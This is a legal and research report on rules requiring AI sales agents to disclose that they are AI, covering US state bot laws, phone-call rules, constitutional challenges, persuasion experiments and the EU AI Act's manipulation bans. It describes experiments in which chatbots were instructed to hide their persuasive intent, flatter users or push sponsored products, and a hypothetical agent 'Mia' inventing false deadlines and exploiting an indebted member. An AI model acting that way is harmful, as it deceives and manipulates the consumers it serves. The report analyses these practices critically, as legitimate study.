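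Colorado has cut back its disclosure rules the most. Its 2024 AI Act required disclosure unless a reasonable person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI, much like Article 50(1), although DLA Piper read the duty as applying only to high-risk uses. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). It requires a notice only when automated technology materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. It exempts advertising, marketing and product recommendations. It also exempts software that chats with consumers, if the software isn't intended for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. So Mia can sell gym memberships in Colorado without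 giving this notice.

Colorado's 2024 act may technically still be in force, because its start date was 30 June 2026 and the replacement law, including its repeal of the old act, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the old act will never take effect. The disagreement has little practical effect. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the old act, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that he confirmed he would not do so over the summer, while the new law was pending.

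A second Colorado act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require operators of publicly accessible conversational AI to tell users that it is AI. However, a machine-written summary on the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists "commerce-related assistance" among the exceptions, which would exempt most selling agents. Mia might not fully fit the exception, because it is partly an engagement agent.

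New York requires advertisers to disclose when a visual or audiovisual advertisement includes a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated figure meant to pass for a human actor. The law doesn't cover sales conversations by text or telephone.

### The same chat in five states

Suppose a visitor to the gym chain's website opens a chat and asks about prices. Mia introduces itself as "Mia from the membership team", correctly quotes $40 a month, offers a genuine discount and takes the visitor's payment. The visitor doesn't ask whether Mia is an AI, and Mia doesn't disclose it.

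The chat is lawful under California's bot law because everything Mia says about the membership is true, even though the introduction may well mislead the visitor about who is writing. In New Jersey the chain broke the law with Mia's first message, if memberships count as merchandise and a chat window counts as a bot. It probably also broke the law in Maine, since a reasonable consumer could easily take "Mia from the membership team" for an employee. It had no duty to disclose in Utah because nobody asked, or in Colorado because a gym membership does not fall within any of the seven fields.

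Small changes to the chat can reverse these answers. If the visitor types "Is this a bot?" and Mia changes the subject, the chain violates Utah's law. If a manager tells Mia to pose as a person and invent a midnight deadline, the chain violates California's. If the conversation moves to the telephone, New Jersey's law no longer applies because it covers only online bots, but Maine's still does.

Showing a notice only to visitors from Maine and New Jersey would save the chain almost nothing, and it often won't know where a new visitor is. Utah's safe harbour has the strictest timing of these rules, so a notice that stays visible throughout the chat and says both "AI" and "not a person" should satisfy all the bot laws. It would probably satisfy Article 50(1) in Europe too.

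### When the agent phones

Mia's calls come under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 federal law that restricts calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, a few weeks after voters in New Hampshire received calls using a clone of President Biden's voice, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ruled that these words cover AI-generated voices. The ruling confirmed that AI sales calls must follow the same rules as robocalls, but did not ban them.

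Under those rules, a business needs the customer's consent before it calls. For marketing calls, the FCC requires written consent. An electronic signature will do, but the form must make clear that the customer is agreeing to marketing calls with an artificial voice, and the business can't require her to agree in order to buy anything. Gym membership does not count as consent. When the call begins, the caller must state which business is responsible for it. The caller must also give a telephone number and an easy way to refuse further calls.

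The US phone rules require the agent to say whom it acts for, but not that it is an AI. An agent that says "This is Mia, calling for" the chain, in a warm human voice, meets the federal identification rule. Article 50(1) does require the agent to say that it is an AI, though arguably not whom it acts for. In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers be required to say at the start of a call that they are using an AI-generated voice, and that consent forms be required to mention AI-generated calls. The FCC had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025, and a business that plans AI calls should check whether the FCC has acted since.

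The consent rule has much stronger enforcement than the state bot laws because the people called can sue. Each can claim $500 per unlawful call, and a court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. If Mia tried to win back 2,000 former members by phoning them without their consent, the chain could face claims of at least $1 million. By comparison, the penalty for a first offence under New Jersey's bot law is $2,500.

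The FCC's ruling now carries less weight in court, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 act. A company could now argue that Congress meant the act to cover recordings, not AI voices that can hold a conversation. That argument seems weak, because a synthesised voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The requirement that consent be *written* looks more vulnerable to challenge, because it comes from the FCC and the act refers only to "prior express consent".

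The restrictions on artificial voices also apply only to calls a business makes, so when a member phones the club and Mia picks up, the 1991 act does not require Mia to identify anyone. The FCC's ruling doesn't affect Mia's texts either, though other parts of the act restrict some marketing texts no matter who writes them.

### Could a court strike these laws down as compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and businesses say things. The gym chain speaks through Mia, so it could argue that a disclosure law forces it to add words to its sales pitch. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a bot-disclosure law, and the outcome would depend largely on which of its existing tests a court applied.

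The test that favours the state comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. Under this test, a state can make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Where this test does not apply, a state that regulates commercial speech usually has to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

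"I am an AI" looks like the kind of statement *Zauderer* covers, because it is a short, factual statement about the seller's own service. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. But it added that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A notice that a caller is an AI is much more like that disclosure than the one the Court rejected.

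A seller's best precedent is *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned an equally factual disclosure. California had required unlicensed pregnancy centres to state in their advertising that they were unlicensed. The Supreme Court held that the requirement failed even under *Zauderer*, because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages could drown out a centre's own message. A seller could likewise object that no state has shown what customers lose when an honest bot doesn't disclose that it is a bot. If customers buy less after seeing the notice, even though the agent told them nothing untrue, the seller would argue that the law makes it lose sales to a prejudice against software, while the state would argue that the lost sales prove customers care about the information.

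Some of these statutes are more exposed to this objection than others. California punishes only knowing deception, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Maine requires a notice only where silence may mislead, and Utah's rule for ordinary sales applies only when the agent would otherwise have to dodge a direct question or lie. New Jersey's law is the hardest to defend because it requires a notice even from a bot that nobody would mistake for a person. It also covers political messages, where courts protect speakers far more strongly, including those who wish to stay anonymous. A court could strike down the political part and keep the sales part. A requirement to give one short notice at the start of a sales chat would probably survive, but a requirement to repeat it with every message would be harder to defend.

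### Can Washington override the states?

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject. Congress has not used this power against state AI laws, although some Republicans have tried. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a renewed attempt in November 2025.

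President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is right that the order cannot repeal a statute, but a state legislature may still prefer to amend a law rather than defend it in court or lose the money.

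Colorado is the main test so far. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the state's 2024 act, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The governor signed the weaker replacement on 14 May.

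The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that was already under way, so this was a limited federal victory. The judge did not find the act unconstitutional. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked for the pause. Polis had called for changes when he signed the act in 2024, and legislators had tried and failed to amend it well before the executive order. The dispute was mainly about the act's rules on algorithmic discrimination, and the requirement to tell customers that they are talking to an AI was a side issue.

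The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, also proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026 under which a state law that pushes developers to alter accurate AI outputs may conflict with Section 5 and be pre-empted by it. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the FTC has the same concern about Colorado's replacement act, because its liability rules put "pressure" on developers. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, its theory is a poor fit for the bot laws, because a notice that Mia is an AI is true and doesn't change any other answer Mia gives. Leaving out the notice may itself be deceptive under Section 5.

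By late November the statement was still a proposal, and neither it nor the task force had led to a court ruling on pre-emption. The bot laws of California, New Jersey, Maine and Utah therefore remain enforceable.

Congress could change that with a statute, but the leading bill would leave these laws mostly intact. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year block on state laws about AI development, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and rules for businesses that deploy AI. In November Trahan called for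 "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and according to Broadband Breakfast the bill's sponsors are already rewriting it to protect stronger state rules.

The state bot laws apply to whoever uses the bot, so these laws should fall within the exception for deployers. A company that both built and uses its agent, as the gym chain did with Mia, might claim the protection meant for developers, but it would still have to persuade a court that telling a customer she is talking to software counts as risk transparency.

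## Does knowing that an agent is an AI change how far it persuades?

Disclosure duties rest on the assumption that customers will be more careful if they know they are dealing with a machine. The outcome of a First Amendment challenge to New Jersey's bot law could also depend on whether disclosure changes what customers do. In most recent experiments with written messages and chat, telling people that the words came from an AI did not measurably change how far they were persuaded, though telling them what the AI was trying to achieve sometimes did.

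### Sales calls

The best-known evidence that disclosure matters is a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from either a voice bot or a human worker. When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

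Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was as good at selling as experienced staff. Luo and colleagues attributed this to a prejudice against machines. The loss of sales was smaller when the bot identified itself later, and among customers who already had experience with AI. European sellers can't delay disclosure, because Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires the notice by the first interaction. The effect of experience suggests that the loss should be smaller now than in 2019, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

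Later field evidence is consistent with that expectation but doesn't prove it. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 11,000 drivers on a Chinese platform that matches trucks with freight. When the voice bot identified itself as a bot, the drivers' response rate fell by about 11%. Part of the difference from the 2019 result may come from the task, since a driver answering a dispatcher is looking for work, not deciding whether to spend money.

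The newest sales figures come from a seller. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales agent on 100 live websites between May and September 2026. The agent is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, with further training on 4.6 million commercial conversations. On the 20 sites that also had human chat staff, the agent introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Of the visitors who chatted with it on those sites, 11.26% went on to order, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person.

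Tannenbaum runs the company that makes the agent, and the trial was not preregistered and had no independent statistical review. The paper gives two different margins for "no worse than humans", 10% in the plan and 7% in the results, though the outcome meets both. More importantly, no version of the agent hid that it was an AI, so the trial cannot show how much the greeting reduced sales. The percentages also leave out visitors who saw the greeting but typed nothing.

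People who open a chat window usually want something, whereas the customers in the 2019 experiment answered calls about an offer they hadn't asked for. Mia, the gym chain's agent, sells through both chats and cold calls, and its notice could reduce its sales more on a cold call than in a chat that the customer started.

Reviews of the wider literature still find some dislike of AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of d = −0.21. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, and an aversion of that size is far smaller than a loss of four sales in five. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, changes quickly and often reflects how researchers study it. Srinivasa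 Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, likewise found that customers respond somewhat less favourably to AI agents on average.

### Labels on arguments

Researchers have tested AI labels more carefully on political messages than on commercial ones. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and gave a third no label. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase differed by 0.11 points between the AI-label and no-label groups, with a 95%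 confidence interval of about two points either way. If the AI label had removed much more than a fifth of the message's effect, the study would probably have detected it.

Labels may still matter for some readers. Older participants changed their views by about three points less when the source was labeled as an AI than when it was labeled as a human. The AI label was also favorable, since it described the AI as an expert.

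Conversations are a closer match for a selling agent than one-way messages, because the agent can reply to the consumer. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held. Half were told they were talking to an AI and half that they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected it was an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

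Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design but found a different result. They recruited 554 people who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and held a conspiracy belief about the disease. Two treatment groups debated that belief with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the belief fell by 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker (d = 0.30 for the difference). To maintain the deception, the study used artificial delays, occasional spelling mistakes and sessions only in office hours.

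Some of that gap may come from the method. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more gullible participants in the human group. But the result held up in several checks, and people may care more about who is advising them when the topic is health. That matters for a gym because its members tell Mia about their injuries.

These experiments also make two different comparisons, both relevant to a disclosure law. Some compare an AI label with no label, which measures how much a notice adds to what people have already guessed, while others compare it with a false human identity, which measures what a company gains by lying. In a text chat, most people may have guessed correctly, so a notice would add little. A phone agent with a human name and a natural voice is closer to the second comparison, where results range from no effect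 in Boissin's experiment to a near doubling in Ballot's.

### Disclosing the aim

The closest test of Article 50 took place in the last week of July 2026, just before the duty began to apply. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to persuade with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat and a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same notice plus the chatbot's aim, its method and the text of its instructions.

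Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI notice, but by only 6.3 points when people also saw the aim and the instructions. The fuller notice was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues. The short notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one without a notice, said they had talked to one.

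It is less clear which part of the fuller notice worked. It told participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds and that it had been instructed to hide this, and the second detail would put many people on their guard. A notice saying "this assistant is here to sell you a membership" would be much milder. Participants also had to stay for at least two rounds of chat, so the experiment cannot show how many would have left after reading either notice. Still, in another experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a warning that the model was politically biased also made it less persuasive.

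### Sponsored books

Disclosing a commercial motive worked less well in the best shopping experiment so far. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page, and others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so those books were no better than the rest.

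On the search page, which listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. The share was 26.8% with an assistant that listed them first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% with an assistant instructed to promote them. The five models did not differ significantly. Another group used the same persuasive assistant but was warned that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

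The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, and the paper's standard errors are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise. The comparison is also less certain because the labelled group took part some weeks after the unlabelled one. The label may have helped a little, but it seems to have left most of the assistant's influence in place.

One reason may be that a label marks only a product, while the assistant persuades throughout the conversation. The assistants rarely invented facts. The two habits that best predicted that a user would choose a sponsored book were raising doubts and caveats about the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way, and those other books carried no label. Some assistants even used the disclosure as a selling point, presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

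Concealment was a worse problem because it made the persuasion harder to detect. When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, participants identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of 9.5%, compared with 17.9% with the openly persuasive assistant and 35.1% with the labels. The share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, still well above the share on the search page.

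### Noticing, trusting and deciding

A notice that an agent is an AI can succeed in three easily confused ways. People may see the notice, trust the agent less, or make a different decision. A company can cite evidence that people saw the notice as proof of compliance, and a survey can easily measure trust, but the effect on consumers' money depends on whether their decisions change.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but they were still about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends.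 The table compares these results with the two previous experiments.

| Notice | Noticing | Trust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 97.8% recalled it | No meaningful change in warmth or perceived manipulation | Opinions moved as far as without it |
| AI label plus aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | People were more aware of a persuasion attempt | About 5 points colder on a 100-point scale; seemed more manipulative | Opinions moved half as far |
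| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | Accuracy in naming promoted books rose to 35.1% | No comparable measure | No significant change in choices |
| AI banner (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No comparable measure | No significant change | No significant change |
| Banner warning of flattery (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No comparable measure | Moral trust fell slightly (d = −0.18) | No significant change |

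Recall is a poor measure even of whether people saw a notice. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no notice remembered seeing one. A company that surveys its customers to show that its notice works could therefore overestimate how many of them saw it.

Much of the evidence that disclosure "backfires" is about trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI. Businesses worry about this loss of trust in whoever uses the tool, but it doesn't follow that the AI's advice lost its influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which readers rated the source of advice as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but their opinion of the advice and their intention to use it stayed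 the same.

A notice that a sales agent is an AI can even raise trust in it. In *Something Smells Fishy*, Hwang, Lee and Yoon (2025) ran five experiments on sales situations where the attempt to persuade was obvious. Consumers found the same kind of message more credible from an AI assistant than from a human one, because they thought an AI was less likely to have hidden motives. The advantage shrank when information about the company reminded them who was behind the assistant.

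This result is awkward for a law that requires only the words "I am an AI". Mia's training score rises with every sign-up and every member who stays, so a customer who relaxes because software earns no commission is mistaken. Here it would be more useful for Mia to say "I act for this company". The European Commission asks agents to say this, but Article 50(1) may not require it.

### From opinions to purchases

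The political experiments are most relevant to consumer agents for what they show about how persuasive an agent can become. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The gym chain used a similar training method on a small scale when it trained Mia on conversations it had scored by sales. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

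It is harder to say whether Mia's file on each member gives it a further advantage. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of an article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 820 people debated either a human or GPT-4. People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal information about them had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Without that information, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant. In Hackenburg's much larger experiments, personalisation mattered less than training and instructions. In the book experiment, readers chose sponsored books more often when the models tailored descriptions to them, but the models chose when to do this, so the tailoring may not have caused the difference.

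Findings on notices carry over less well. Participants who move a slider ten points towards a policy spend no money, and the book buyers weren't spending their own. Someone who has to pay 40 euros a month has more reason to act on a warning. But customers already expect a shop's assistant to sell, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosing an intent to persuade added little where the intent was already plain. The halving of the effect that they found may therefore overstate how much a notice would protect Mia on the gym's own website. It may be a better guide to a general-purpose assistant that people think of as neutral, or to a companion chatbot that starts recommending products.

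Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which customers spend their own money with a current AI sales agent and are randomly assigned to see or not see a notice that it is an AI. Such an experiment would settle the question, but companies in the EU can no longer lawfully run it by withholding the notice from a random group of customers. Since August 2026, they may omit the notice only if customers plainly know already that they are dealing with an AI, and those customers would learn nothing from it. Companies can still compare different wordings, and regulators could ask them for the results.

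### Reasons to disclose anyway

If a notice rarely changes how far an agent persuades, it needs another justification. *Disclosure By Design* (Summerfield, 2026) lists three harms to people who don't know that they are talking to an AI: they may share sensitive information they would have withheld, trust its advice too much, or fall for fraud. None of these harms depends on whether the AI persuades them in an argument. A member who tells Mia about a diagnosis may think she is confiding in one sympathetic receptionist, when she is adding to a record that the chain's sales software will use in every later conversation.

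Autonomy also provides a simpler argument for disclosure. Someone who stays on the phone out of courtesy because she thinks she is talking to a human employee is entitled to know that it is an AI, even if she would have bought the same membership knowing that.

Disclosure also helps people hold a company to account. A customer who knows that an offer came from software can ask for the log, complain to the authority that supervises AI, and question whether any employee checked the software's statements. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The plain AI notice had no such effect, so it makes it easier for a customer to complain but does little to make her suspicious.

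Lawmakers may expect too much of the notice. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels that change how people see an AI, but not how it influences them, may offer a false sense of protection. The experiments would also give little support to a seller who argued that seeing "AI" at the top of the chat gave a customer fair warning of whatever followed.

A customer who is told that she is talking to an AI can ask for a human, which she is unlikely to do if she thinks she already has one. Summerfield wants AI models to identify themselves whenever somebody asks, so that people can check during the conversation without relying on a label that the business controls. But Article 50 does not oblige the business to provide a person. The member who wants to cancel writes late in the evening, and Mia can transfer customers only during office hours. The member can therefore learn that Mia is software and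 still have no human to talk to before the discount expires.

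## Which manipulative techniques does the EU AI Act ban?

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU bans, and it can apply to Mia's sales pitch even after Mia has identified itself as an AI. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception of anybody. Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, and most sales pressure isn't harmful enough to qualify.

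The AI Act leaves the main terms of both bans undefined. While the law was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed definitions of subliminal, deceptive and purposefully manipulative techniques, but the final text defines none of these terms. The most detailed interpretation is the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the European Commission published in February and formally adopted in July. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

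These bans apply to deployers as well as providers, whereas Article 50(1) applies only to providers. A gym that rents a ready-made sales agent is therefore responsible for how it uses the agent, even if the vendor's contract forbids manipulative uses. The vendor must also build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable manipulation.

### The technique

Under Article 5(1)(a), the AI system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. One of the three is enough.

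Subliminal techniques influence people without their conscious awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice or words hidden under other sounds. The original proposal covered only these, and the European Parliament pushed to add the other two types, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The addition matters for AI sales agents because they mostly use words that customers can read or hear. The European Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. An agent that keeps talking about a discount to distract from a renewal clause might qualify.

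Purposefully manipulative techniques are those "designed or objectively aim[ing]" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. The Commission gives as one example a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages, which is close to what Mia does with its file on each member.

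Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, such as an invented deadline, with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A language model's occasional false statements, like Mia once getting a club's opening hours wrong, may not count if the provider has warned users about such errors, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

### The effect on the decision

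The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Because an effect is enough, an authority does not have to prove that anyone intended to distort the person's behaviour.

The technique must substantially impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour. The last requirement is unusual because shops do not normally tell customers how a sales pitch influences them.

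It is enough for an authority to show that a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision, without showing that a particular customer changed her mind. The Commission borrows this test from the UCPD, but also allows authorities to consider a specific individual where manipulation is so personalised that the average person is a poor guide. With a selling agent, the best evidence may be the company's own test results. If the company has tested a deadline against an ordinary offer, the results show how many more customers stayed because of the deadline.

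### Lawful persuasion

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation, which is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, from persuasion. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate it. For example, openly analysing customers' emotions to improve support is persuasion, while secretly detecting emotions to offer higher prices when someone is most likely to buy is manipulation.

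Consent can also make a technique lawful. For example, a language course may use subliminal methods if learners know about them and freely agree. Compliance with data protection and consumer law counts in a company's favour. The AI Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

Read literally, the Commission's description of persuasion calls for a system to explain its objectives and align the interests of both sides. Few sales conversations do either, and Mia does not explain that its training score rose with every member it kept. If everything short of this description were manipulation, much ordinary selling would involve a forbidden technique and would be lawful only because it does not cause the harm the ban requires.

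### How much harm is significant?

The European Commission says the harms covered by the ban can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and gives the example of a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. It sets no threshold in euros for financial harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that the banned practices include AI dark patterns designed to manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments", which suggests that small losses would not qualify.

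Authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission uses companion apps to show that whether the ban applies depends largely on harm. An app that makes users emotionally dependent and risks suicidal behaviour may be banned, but one that uses a human-like personality to increase engagement is not if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

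Repeated small losses to one person can add up to significant harm, because the Commission takes cumulative effects into account. It is less clear whether small losses spread across many people can. Suppose false deadlines keep 10,000 members paying 30 euros a month for three months longer than they wanted. Each member loses 90 euros, and together they lose 900,000. Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a "group of persons", and the Commission considers the number of people affected relevant. But it also writes that the individual effects should be "always material and significant". On that reading, the number of people affected can make serious individual harm worse, but 10,000 trivial losses do not add up to significant harm. A court could give more weight to the word "group", though the Commission's advice to interpret the bans narrowly weighs against this.

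The harm need not have happened yet, as long as it is reasonably likely. Whether it is reasonably likely depends partly on what the company could have foreseen and what precautions it took. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a provider could not know about, such as events in a user's private life that make her depressed. This exclusion would be a weaker defense for Mia, because members tell Mia about their private lives and it keeps a record.

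### Exploiting a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative or deceptive technique. It also does not require the system to appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the European Commission assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

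Age covers both children and older people. An agent could break the rule by targeting older people with unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments. The Commission's example for disability is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.

The third category, the hardest to define, includes people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission mostly means lasting circumstances but says temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may also count. Its example is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. The Commission excludes loneliness and grievances because anybody can experience them, although exploiting them may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

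Exploitation means making use of a person's vulnerability. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. The company may still be in breach if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but does nothing to correct the problem.

### Two versions of Mia

The member who hasn't visited for six weeks writes that she thinks she should cancel. In the first version, Mia replies that she is one of the club's most committed members and can have 25% off if she decides by midnight. The deadline is false, since Mia would offer the same discount the next day. The member stays for three more months at 30 euros a month.

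In the second version, another member has missed two payments. She writes late at night that debt collectors keep phoning and that she can't sleep. Mia bases its pitch on these facts and tells her that a coaching plan will give her back control of her life. She signs a two-year contract at 190 euros a month, or 4,560 euros in total.

| Element | False deadline, tested under Article 5(1)(a) | Member in debt, tested under Article 5(1)(b) |
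|---|---|---|
| Technique or vulnerability | Met: the deadline is deceptive | Probably met: Mia uses her over-indebtedness to sell |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Probably met | Probably met |
| Appreciably impaired ability to decide | Arguable: she knows the price but not that she has time to think | Not required |
| A decision she would not otherwise have taken | Probably met: she was about to cancel | Probably met, as part of the distortion: she had not asked for coaching |
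| Significant harm | Not met: 90 euros, and she can leave at the end of any month | Probably met: 4,560 euros of new commitments for someone who can't pay her bills |

The false deadline falls outside the ban because it causes too little harm. The flattery does not change that, and neither would a dozen more false deadlines for the same member unless the losses became serious.

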